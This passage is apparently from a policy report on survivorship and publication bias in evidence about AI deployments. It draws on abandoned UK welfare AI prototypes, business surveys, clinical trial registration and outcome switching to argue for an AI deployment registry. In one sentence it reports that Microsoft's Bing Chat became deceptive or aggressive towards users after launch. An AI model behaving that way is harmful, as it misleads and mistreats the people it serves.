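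Most respondents said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build or stop a system. Many expected to return to the abandoned project when they had more time or staff, and three said buying or outsourcing had proved cheaper or easier. An organisation asked why it abandoned a system might therefore have to reconstruct its reasons, and might not agree that it had abandoned anything.

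### The UK welfare department's prototypes

Public bodies sometimes have to reveal projects that would otherwise stay hidden. In the Guardian article *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*, Booth (2025) used freedom of information requests to show that UK ministers had shut down or dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. The prototypes were meant to improve staff training and job centres, speed up disability payments and modernise communications. Officials had admitted internally that it was a challenge to make AI systems "scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested".

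The Independent reported that in November, only weeks earlier, the department had presented two of these projects as examples of how AI could support its staff. They were A-cubed and Aigent, which summarised evidence for the letters that tell people whether they will get a disability benefit.

It is debatable whether the department abandoned A-cubed. In a written answer to Parliament on 5 December (Department for Work and Pensions, 2024), a minister described it as a proof of concept, a small version built to test whether an idea is feasible. It helped job centre staff find guidance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The minister said the department had completed it successfully and then created another tool. By this account, A-cubed ended because the department had finished testing the idea, but the Guardian counted it among the failures. Both descriptions could be honest,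 and an outsider would need the test results to choose between them.

Booth's article also refers to both "prototypes" and "pilots", so it is unclear whether the department withdrew these systems or cancelled them before use. Amnesty International, which campaigns against the department's use of this technology, describes a "constant cycle" of testing, deploying and withdrawing systems, and says this cycle has made benefits harder to get for disabled people and people in poverty. If so, some of the systems the department withdrew did affect claimants.

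A freedom of information request can reveal a project's results as well as the fact that it ended. In *Reports and assessments relating to AI Document Understanding*, Social Security Scotland released a report on an AI assistant for its client advisers, which it had tried as a proof of concept and not taken further. It said two of the requester's other questions did not apply because the project had stopped.

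These requests work only when somebody knows roughly what to ask for. They also apply only to public bodies, so nobody could have used one to find out about Amazon's hiring tool. And because they produce individual cases rather than a total number of projects, they can't show how common abandonment is. The UK's Government Digital Service published something closer to a total for one of its teams in *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars Programme* (2025). The team had built 22 AI prototypes, and 11 were at the alpha or beta stage, which come before a full launch. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many of the other 11 the team had stopped, or why.

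### Surveys of companies

Surveys of businesses provide abandonment rates, which the case collections can't. In the best-known survey, the financial information company S&P Global (2025) questioned 1,006 middle and senior managers and IT staff in North America and Europe. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before they reached routine live use rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects between proof of concept and broad adoption.

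The 42% is the share of companies that abandoned more than half of their AI projects, not the share of companies that abandoned any project or the share of all projects that were abandoned. The 46% is an average across organisations, so a firm with three projects counts as much as one with three hundred.

The survey also does not clearly separate cancelled systems from withdrawn ones. In a later summary, S&P Global (2025) described the 46% as projects that organisations scrapped "prior to production", whereas the original wording was before "broad adoption". A chatbot that one department used for six months before the company dropped it would count under the original wording but not the later one, because it had reached production but not broad adoption. The later summary also dates the survey's figures on generative AI use to late 2024, so these rates describe an earlier generation of systems.

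In a newer survey, from late 2025, the research firm Gartner (2026) asked 782 people in charge of their companies' IT infrastructure how their AI projects had turned out. They said that 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell somewhere in between. Many of those who had seen a failure said that they had expected too much too soon, and 38% blamed poor or scarce data. Even the 20% is not an abandonment rate, because a company might keep running a system that never earned back its cost.

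A second Gartner survey (2026) of 1,303 respondents, conducted between January and April, found that only 22% of organisations had successfully expanded AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. About 11% did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. An organisation in that position is unlikely to have kept a complete list of the projects it stopped.

Two other widely quoted Gartner figures are forecasts. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reports the firm's prediction that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025 because of poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. Reuters' *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be scrapped by 2027* (2025) covers a similar forecast about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their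 own, and gives cost and unclear value as the reasons. Of all these reasons, only inadequate risk controls has much to do with safety, and neither forecast is evidence of what companies did.

None of these rates measures harm. A company that scrapped 46% of its AI projects because the software cost more than the staff time it saved would give S&P Global the same answer as a company that scrapped 46% because its chatbots gave customers dangerous advice. The survey hints at a connection, since companies with higher failure rates were more likely to meet resistance from customers and employees and to worry about their reputation. But this comparison is between companies, so it doesn't show that the projects they dropped were the ones people had objected to.

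Official surveys are much larger but collect less information about businesses that stop using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a US Census Bureau survey that received about 117,000 responses over one winter, from roughly 10% of the businesses it approached. In April 2026, about 18% of businesses were using AI. The core questions ask whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. A business that tried AI and gave it up answers "no" to the first question, as does one that never tried it. The Bureau surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year, so it could in principle count the firms that change from "yes" to "no", but that count would not show which systems they dropped or what went wrong.

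### Whether anyone has measured the skew

No known study has measured how much leaving out abandoned systems distorts the evidence from AI deployments. A researcher would have to follow a fixed list of deployments, as Elton and colleagues did with mutual funds, and compare the harm done by those that organisations kept with the harm done by those they stopped. Without such a study, researchers can only infer the size of the bias from the reasons people give for stopping deployments and from experience in other fields.

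Some writers argue that evidence about AI is skewed but don't try to estimate by how much. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) claims that selective disclosure by companies is one of several biases in the evidence policymakers see. Its example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes became deceptive or aggressive towards users after its launch in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had happened. The example is fair, but Microsoft kept the product, so abandonment doesn't explain why the evidence is missing.

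The closest thing to a measurement comes from medical research on AI, where researchers often register their studies. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* followed 136 AI trials that had finished before 2021 and found that only 41 (30%) had disclosed results within three years. Comparable studies of other trials found rates such as 61% within two years for cancer trials and 31% within three years for trials at a Spanish hospital. The paper suggests that AI trials may have lower disclosure rates partly because the law often requires other trials to report results. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the number of completed studies without posted results had grown along with the number of new studies.

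About 70% of the results were missing after three years, but this does not show that they were worse than the published ones. Researchers may have been busy, or may have thought a small exploratory study was not worth writing up. Trials are also more controlled than ordinary use, and many of these AI tools may never have gone beyond a trial.

It seems fairly uncommon for AI trials to end early. *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI* found 485 completed trials in which AI was the main intervention and 51 that researchers had ended, suspended or called off, just under 10% of the total. This is far below S&P Global's 46%, probably because teams register a trial only once they have a system that works well enough to test on patients. Most of the projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey would have failed before that point.

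Abandoned systems can drop out of research without anyone intending to hide them, as reviews of products on the market show. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a study of what suppliers say their products are for, began with 203 products for analysing medical images. It left out 3 because they had been discontinued and 46 because the supplier did not reply. Leaving out discontinued products makes sense when the question is what hospitals can buy today. The number discontinued is also small, but it includes only products that ended while still on the list, not those that ended earlier. The 46 others are a bigger gap, and some of their suppliers may have been going out of business.

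Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, compared 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe with the 100 in an earlier review to see how the published evidence had changed between 2020 and 2023. This kind of comparison is open to survivorship bias. If suppliers dropped products that had no published studies, the proportion with evidence would rise even without any new research. Ruling that out would require knowing which of the original 100 products had disappeared by 2023 and what evidence each had.

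## Registering before the start, and what it did to unpublished negative results

If the law had made GlaxoSmithKline register its three trials of paroxetine in young people before enrolling anyone, doctors could have found three entries but only one published article. Under the ICMJE's 2004 rule, each entry must include a unique identifying number, a contact and the expected date of the last follow-up. Readers can use the number to match a published article to its entry. The entry remains even if the researchers don't publish, so anyone can count the trial as missing once the expected date has passed.

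A list of trials registered late will tend to omit the same trials that journals do, because people who don't want to publish a disappointing trial usually don't want to register it either.

Prospective registration could reduce the harm from publication bias in two ways. Someone reviewing the evidence can see how many trials are missing and trust the published ones less. Researchers may also publish more of their negative results because they know outsiders would notice if they didn't. The first benefit needs only prompt and complete entries, but the second depends on how researchers respond.

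### What journals left out about antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, and its files work rather like a registry. Companies send the agency their trial plans before the trials start, and to get a drug approved they must later report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA's reviews of approved drugs are public, so researchers can compare the full set of trials with those published in journals.

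Turner, who had criticised the state of trial registries in 2004, made this comparison with four colleagues in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they never published 22, published 11 in articles that conveyed a positive result, and published 3 as negative or questionable.

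Someone reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed successful, while the true success rate was 51%.

Missing trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to the difference. If the 11 misleading articles had been accurate, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been reported as positive. So the missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the misleading articles raised it to 94%. A registry entry that records only a trial's existence can reveal the missing trials, but to catch the misleading articles, a reader also needs to know which measures of success the researchers chose in advance.

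The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average effect size, a standardised measure of the difference between patients on the drug and those on a placebo, was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

Companies had registered all of these trials with the FDA, but 23 were never published in a journal. Registering trials with a regulator seems to do little to encourage publication if doctors and other researchers don't look at the regulator's files.

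In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. In the table, a trial counts as accurately reported if the journal article's conclusion about whether the drug had worked matched the FDA's.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Number of trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
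| Average effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 11% represents 4 trials out of 37, because the follow-up seems to have classified one of the older trials differently.

The exaggeration halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell less as a share of the true effect, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had smaller effects. When Turner and colleagues included only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

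Of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs, journals reported 7 accurately and never published 6. The other 2 appeared only in an article that pooled them and highlighted a positive result. A reader who took that article at face value would have counted 17 successes among 24 published trials, or 71%, compared with the FDA's figure of 50%.

The follow-up gives registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials it lists, and all 22 were published in some form. Only 2 of the 8 trials without a number were. We would expect this pattern if public registration made trials harder to hide, but 5 of the 6 unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about that drug could explain most of it.

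### How journal editors made researchers register

The US registration law of 1997 had only partly worked. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that between May and July 2004, drug companies had registered only 66% of the trials the law covered. The National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, had registered 95% of the trials it was funding.

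Registrations rose sharply after the journal editors announced in September 2004 that they would reject unregistered trials. Wayant and colleagues report that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov grew from 13,153 before the policy took effect to 22,714 a month afterwards. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that registrations by universities surged most sharply before the deadline, probably because academic careers depend on publication. According to the ICMJE, the registry held more than 40,000 trials by April 2007 and was gaining over 200 a week.

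Much of the initial surge must have come from the backlog of trials already under way, whose entries were not prospective.

Japan's experience allows a comparison between the journals' rule and government pressure. Tang, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2013), in *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, counted the trials without industry funding that Japanese researchers entered in the country's largest registry. Registrations peaked around the editors' deadline, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. In April 2007 the health ministry made registration a condition of applying for its research grants, but this had no obvious effect. Rapid, steady growth began only in April 2009, when the government's ethics guidelines, which had no legal force, first called for researchers to register all trials. The growth may also have had other causes, since in 2008 the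 editors had extended their rule to early-stage trials and the registry had joined an international network.

Many researchers registered their trials too late, after the first participant had joined. Only 10.9% of the Japanese entries were public before that point, compared with 48% in a study of ClinicalTrials.gov. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues examined 322 trials in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (2016). Of these, 133 had started in July 2005 or later, when the editors required prospective registration. Researchers had registered 52% of those 133 before the start or within a month of it, and had not registered 17% at all.

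The rule's timing probably explains part of this. Editors see a trial only when researchers submit it for publication, so a team that keeps its results private never has to show them that it registered. The rule can still get such trials registered if researchers register at the start to keep the option of publishing. But they have little reason to do so if journals accept late registration, and Turner and colleagues report that many journals that claim to support the rule still publish trials registered late or never.

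### Whether publication bias fell

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, of treatments, found an abrupt change in antidepressant research. They combined the 74 trials from Turner's first study with 31 trials of newer drugs. Of the 52 negative or questionable trials, 27 remained unpublished, and all 27 had ended before 2004. All 25 of the trials that ended in 2004 or later reached journals, including 9 negative ones.

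The two papers cover almost the same trials, so this is weaker confirmation of the 2022 follow-up than it may seem. But it suggests that the six missing trials of newer drugs were old ones. If so, the follow-up probably understates the change, because it grouped trials by when the FDA approved the drug instead of when the trial ended.

The dates also make it hard to give prospective registration all the credit. A trial that ended in 2004 had almost certainly started before the editors announced their rule, and the law required registration for only 14 of the 25 later trials. Companies may have registered some of the others partway through, or published them because of the lawsuit over paroxetine. Even published negative results were not easy to find, since other papers cited positive trials about three times as often.

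Chong, Imberger and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research*, used a method that could track the publication of trials whether or not they had been registered. They took summaries of randomised trials from the annual meetings of the American Society of Anesthesiologists and searched for a journal article on each trial. The sample had 1,052 trials from 2001 to 2004, before the editors' rule, and 1,049 from 2010 to 2016.

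In the earlier period, 58% of the trials with positive results and 41% of those without reached a journal. In the later period, the figures were 53% and 47%. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if results made no difference to the odds of publication, fell from 2.01 to 1.28. This fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it happened partly because a smaller share of positive trials reached journals. Nearly half of all trials in each period remained unpublished.

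Researchers had prospectively registered only 21% of the later trials, so widespread compliance can't explain the improvement. Chong and colleagues suggest the rule may have discouraged small, weak trials, which might reach journals only when their results are positive. The number of randomised trials at the meetings did fall by about 14 a year between 2010 and 2016. But the summaries scored about the same for quality in both periods, which gives this explanation little support.

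*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All 25 of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

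Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them reach journals, so a change in publication bias is unlikely to explain the result. They think researchers may have lost the freedom to choose a favourable measure after seeing the data. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers could have presented those as their main findings, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

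Registration may explain less of the drop in positive results than it appears to. Kaplan and Irvin checked only whether a trial was in the registry before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Most were probably under way before they could be registered there. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause.

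Cancer research provides evidence against a large effect. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, examined 137 articles about 25 newly approved cancer drugs. If registration led researchers to publish more negative results, published trials that were registered should have favoured the new drugs less often than the rest. Instead, 67% of articles on registered trials reported a favourable main result, compared with 53% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank after adjustment for trial size, funding and design.

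This study has its own survivorship problem. It included only drugs that the FDA had approved, because the agency provides no list of those it never approved. It also could not examine unpublished trials. It counted a trial as registered if the entry dated from any year before the first publication. Companies could therefore have waited to register a trial until they expected a good result, and Rasmussen and colleagues suggest this may have happened.

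Across 32 groups of similar trials, Dechartres and colleagues found, as expected, that treatments looked more effective in trials registered late or not at all. The odds ratios were about 19% more favourable, but the uncertainty range just included no difference. Prospectively registered trials also tended to be larger, and smaller trials often report bigger effects.

Publication bias seems to have fallen in antidepressant and anaesthesia research, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to registration. The 2007 law added a duty to report results during the same years, and lawsuits and critical studies had drawn attention to hidden antidepressant trials. Turner and colleagues think policy changes played a major role, but accept that substantial improvement might have happened without them. Bias fell in anaesthesia research even though most researchers had not registered in advance,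 which supports their caution.

The evidence that early lists help outsiders find missing trials is much stronger. Turner, de Vries and Chong could count unpublished trials because they had the FDA's files or a conference's summaries. Rasmussen and colleagues had no such list for cancer drugs, so they could not say how many trials were missing.

### What could take the journals' place for AI

Most organisations that deploy AI don't need journals, so registration would have to be a condition of something else they want, such as procurement contracts, market access, public funding or insurance. The medical evidence suggests that organisations should have to register before they know how well their systems work, and that somebody should check the date of each entry.

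Procurement would be the simplest place to start. A government could refuse to pay for an AI system until the agency buying it had made a registry entry. This rule would cover products that public bodies buy from outside suppliers, such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used. The timing would also be good, because the agency would not yet know how well the product would work for it. But the rule would not cover free trials, new AI features in software that an agency already owns, or anything an agency builds for itself, such as the 22 prototypes from a team at the UK's Government Digital Service. It would also not cover the private sector unless large companies imposed the same condition on their suppliers.

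A market access rule would forbid companies from selling an AI product until they had registered it. It could cover sales to both public and private buyers, including employers who use video interview software. The FDA's control over drug sales is the closest precedent, and it explains why Turner could find the negative antidepressant trials. But the FDA's public reviews cover only approved drugs. An AI registry that published entries only for products that reached the market would similarly hide those that failed in pilots.

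A market access rule could also miss abandoned deployments if it registers only products. If 100 hospitals buy the same system for sorting patients and 28 stop using it, a product registry would still show one product on sale. To record the 28 withdrawals, each hospital would have to make its own entry, so the rule would have to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it. It would then also cover tools that companies build for their own use, such as Amazon's hiring software.

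Funders could make registration a condition of a grant, which would cover university projects, publicly funded hospital pilots and some work by start-ups. The medical evidence is mixed. The National Institutes of Health had registered nearly all of the trials it was required to, while Japan's grant condition had no visible effect on registrations. Funders may need to check entries and withhold money from unregistered projects. Even then, a grant condition would miss the many systems that companies fund themselves, including most of the abandoned projects in S&P Global's survey.

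Insurers could refuse to cover harm from AI systems that a customer had not registered. This might reach private hospitals, employers and other businesses that no public buyer or funder deals with. It would miss organisations that insure themselves, as many governments and large companies do, and those willing to go without cover. An insurer that asks about AI only at the annual renewal could also miss a pilot that began and ended between renewals. Insurers may also prefer to keep the list private, since knowing which systems fail would help them set prices. Other buyers would then not learn of the failures, just as doctors who prescribed paroxetine did not learn of its unpublished negative results.

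Of these four gates, only a market access rule that included internal use would probably have covered Amazon's tool. It would need a law and a way to find organisations that ignored it. A company testing software on its own job applicants could easily fail to register, and outsiders would have no file like the FDA's to check.

AI systems also lack the expected end date that makes missing trial results easy to notice. Even in medicine, an entry that nobody updates can be misleading. The registry showed no published results for some 90% of the Japanese trials, but Tang and colleagues point out that some were still running and that researchers may have forgotten to update others after publishing. A hospital's entry for an AI system could stay unchanged for five years whether the system was in daily use or the hospital had dropped it after two months. To tell the difference, a reviewer would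 need the hospital to confirm at fixed intervals that the system was still running.

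## Fixing the measures of success in advance

The 11 journal articles that presented negative or questionable antidepressant trials as successes show why registries also record how researchers plan to judge a treatment. The most important part of that plan is the primary measure, which is meant to determine whether the treatment worked.

Suppose researchers test a treatment that does nothing on ten independent measures, using the usual 5% test, which a useless treatment passes by luck one time in twenty. The chance that it fails all ten tests is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that it passes at least one is about 40%. Naming a single measure in advance would have limited the chance of a false success to 5%. If the researchers report only the measure that showed success, readers can't tell their trial from one that named a single measure in advance.

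The 40% is somewhat too high for a typical trial. The usual test counts differences in either direction, so half of the lucky results would make the treatment look worse than no treatment. The chance of at least one lucky result in the treatment's favour is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. Measures also tend to overlap, since a patient who sleeps better will often report a better mood. This overlap usually lowers the chance further.

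Choosing the measure after seeing the data can also hide a real harm. If an AI system worsens ten independent measures of safety, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the chance that the study misses at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An organisation that chooses afterwards can therefore usually find a measure that shows no significant harm.

### How common switching was, and still is

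Before public registries were common, detecting outcome switching usually required access to a trial's protocol, the full research plan. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues published two studies comparing protocols with published results. One found that the primary measures differed in 40% of trials, and the other found that 62% of trials had changed, added or left out at least one primary measure (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013, *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*).

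In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues used registry entries instead. They examined 323 trials and found that researchers had properly registered only 147, meaning that the entry gave a clear primary measure and was made before the study ended. In 46 of those (31%), the published measures differed from the registered ones. The standard was lenient, because a researcher could have met it after seeing most of the data.

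*Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder, 2015) applied a stricter standard to five leading psychiatry journals, all of which required prospective registration. Of 181 trials that should have complied, only 60 had registered before enrolment and described their primary measures clearly. Seventeen of the 60 then published different primary measures or took them at different times. The other 43 seemed to match, but in 17 of them the researchers had edited the registry entry after the trial began, in one case after submitting the article. That left 26 trials, 14% of the total, that registered clear primary measures before enrolment, left the entry unchanged and followed it in the article.

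The largest review of this research is *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which combined 89 articles published up to December 2019. Seventy of them covered primary measures, in 6,314 studies. The review estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary measure, and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary measure. The next table gives its estimates for each kind of change to a primary measure. The last row covers changes to the timing of any measure.

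| Change between plan and publication | Share of studies (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Primary measure demoted to secondary | 6–10% |
| Primary measure left out | 6–12% |
| New primary measure added | 7–11% |
| Secondary measure promoted to primary | 4–6% |
| Timing of measurement changed | 6–16% |

The range of 29% to 37% is for the average across the articles, whose results varied widely. The review calculated that the figure in a new article of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 68%. It also could not separate honest changes from concealed ones as well as intended, because many articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change or had registered on time.

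Switching primary measures remains common in newer trials. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues randomly sampled 130 trials published in 2024 across all of medicine. Researchers had prospectively registered 69 of them (53%), but changed a primary measure in 24 of those (35%). Only 37 of the 130 were both registered on time and published without a substantial change. When researchers registered late, the median delay was 632 days.

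The studies used different documents and different kinds of trial, so the difference between Chan's 40% and 62% and the third of trials that switch today does not show that registration helped. The 2023 review also found no sign that the rate depended on an article's year of publication.

Researchers do not always switch measures to get a better result. The 2023 review estimated that between 49% and 66% of discrepancies favoured statistically significant findings. Howard, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome reporting bias is a problem in high impact factor neurology journals*, found that 66% of the 82 discrepancies they could assess did so. However, the review found that studies with discrepancies were no more likely to contain significant results than studies without them. Some discrepancies are probably due to careless form-filling, although a reader can rarely tell which.

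### The COMPare project

Most researchers who studied switching counted cases and published the total. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tried to get each case corrected. They checked every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines that requires trial reports to include every measure planned in advance, and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

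For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if there was none. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for every planned measure and any new ones. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. If the article declared a change to a measure, the team counted that measure as correctly reported. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

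The team assessed 67 trials, which had planned 97 primary and 818 secondary measures, or nearly 14 per trial. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary measures and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new measures without saying they were new. In 58 trials (87%) there was at least one undeclared discrepancy, though in some of these it involved only a secondary measure. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) had a planned primary measure that was not reported in any form.

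Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* published its letters only as online comments, and *Annals* put all of its letters online but printed only some. *The Lancet* printed its letters after an average of 150 days, although it gave readers only two weeks to write in. Of the 58 trials, only one, a *BMJ* trial of computerised therapy, received a formal correction to its reported measures.

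In its defence, *NEJM* denied ever having required authors to follow CONSORT. Both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned measure, though the average article in the sample included more than five new measures without declaring them as new. *JAMA* considered the people who run the registries responsible for errors in registry entries. *NEJM* pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, though this can take up to seven hours.

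The *Annals* editors made the most substantial objection, arguing that planned measures can turn out to be poor and that advance planning is "not an altar at which to worship". They had reviewed the articles and found nothing that would change how a reader should interpret the trials. They may well have been right about many of them, since omitting a secondary measure often makes no difference to the main conclusion. But CONSORT already allows researchers to replace a poor measure if they disclose the change, and readers can't judge whether an undisclosed change matters.

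Goldacre and colleagues were a party to this dispute, so their account is not neutral. But they published every coding sheet, which let the editors and researchers they had criticised look for mistakes, and these critics found two errors among 756 discrepancies. *NEJM* also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, all six claims were wrong, and in one of them *NEJM* had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

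The team considered continuing beyond the first six weeks but decided against it because the workload was heavy and the journals rejected most of the letters.

### Who compares the article with the plan

Peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess an article before publication, could catch switching. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, and only 232 (34%) had looked at the trial's registry entry. The true share may be lower, because only 37.5% of those approached gave usable answers, and many respondents had reviewed for prestigious journals, where reviewers are probably more aware of registration.

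Of the reviewers who checked the registry and found a difference, 89% mentioned it in their comments and 20% advised the editor to reject the article. Reviewers who did not check most often said that the manuscript gave no registration number or that they had no time. About a quarter of them thought registry information was not useful for reviewing, and 13 had assumed that the journal had already checked.

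If inconvenience were the main obstacle, giving reviewers the information should help. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* tested this at 13 medical journals. Each journal's reviewers worked as usual until a randomly chosen time, then began to receive a sheet with the trial's registration date and registered primary measures, which editors could also see. Of the articles the journals published, 38% matched a clear, prospectively registered measure before the change and 40% after it. The study found no sign of a large benefit but was too small to rule out a modest one.

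Assigning one person to check manuscripts against their registrations may work better. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), two journals gave 21 manuscripts an extra reviewer who did only this. Authors addressed most of the points these reviewers raised. This was a feasibility study without a comparison group, so it shows that journals can do this, but not how much switching it would prevent.

Registration thus made switching measures much easier to prove without giving anyone a strong reason to stop it. A researcher who switches may get a more impressive article, and the likely consequence is a critical letter that the journal might not print. Reviewers, editors and registry staff can each believe that checking is someone else's job. In the later heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied, researchers reported the main result even when another measure looked better, perhaps because their funder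 was closely involved.

### Legitimate changes, vague entries and a stronger remedy

A rule against every change would also do harm, because researchers may discover that patients can't tolerate a planned test, or that a questionnaire doesn't measure what they thought it did. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their own plan at the end of the project and declared both in the article. One made their results comparable with an earlier review, and the other responded to editors who had said that protocols were more reliable than registry entries.

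Such openness is rare. The 2023 review estimated that only 4% to 19% of studies with a discrepancy disclosed one. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* compared 102 pairs of registered and published primary measures from early pandemic trials and found 45 discrepancies. The trials' researchers had justified none of them, even though the pandemic gave them better reasons than usual for changing a plan.

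A vague registry entry lets researchers switch measures without creating a visible discrepancy. The COVID-19 study counted a measure as completely defined if its description gave both the method and the time of measurement. Only 44% of the measures in registry entries were completely defined, compared with 84% of those in journal articles. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* quotes a 2013 warning about researchers who register "pain" and later publish whichever assessment of pain gave a significant result. The study that gave the warning found some discrepancy in all 69 trial reports it examined, but only 21 of the discrepancies were unambiguous.

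Late entries can also mislead readers. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* argues that registering a trial after it has begun may be worse than not registering it, because readers assume a registered trial followed a plan made in advance. The danger is smaller if the registry shows the date of each entry and keeps every earlier version. Scott and colleagues could not check for edits in three of their 43 apparently matching trials because the registries did not track changes.

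*Registered reports* are a stronger remedy. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, if the researchers carry out the plan properly. This removes most of the reward for switching measures, since a disappointing result no longer threatens publication. Reviewers can also ask what "pain" means while the answer can still affect the study.

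Funders can encourage researchers to choose registered reports. For *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prowse, Brazzelli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people who fund, run or oversee trials. A Norwegian investigator described a two-stage application process in which the funder supported every second-stage applicant who had agreed to a registered report, but only about half of the others.

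The case for registered reports rests more on these incentives than on experiments. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies of reforms meant to make research more reliable, including registered reports, and only five of the studies were randomised experiments. Researchers who choose a registered report may already be more careful than those who don't.

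### Trials of medical AI

These rules already cover some AI systems, because a study that assigns patients to care with or without an AI tool is a clinical trial. *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the rules work for such research. According to a summary of the same title by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2025), the researchers found 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings, of which 1,863 (under 7%) gave a trial registration number. Many of the rest were probably not trials and had no need to register. A registration number also doesn't show that researchers registered on time.

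When He and colleagues compared registry entries with published results, they found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases. This is well above the roughly one third that other studies have found across medicine, but the figures are not directly comparable because selective reporting may include more than a changed primary measure. He and colleagues also found that publications understated how often adverse events occurred, which they called alarming. Incomplete reporting of harm is a more serious problem for safety evidence than exaggerated benefit.

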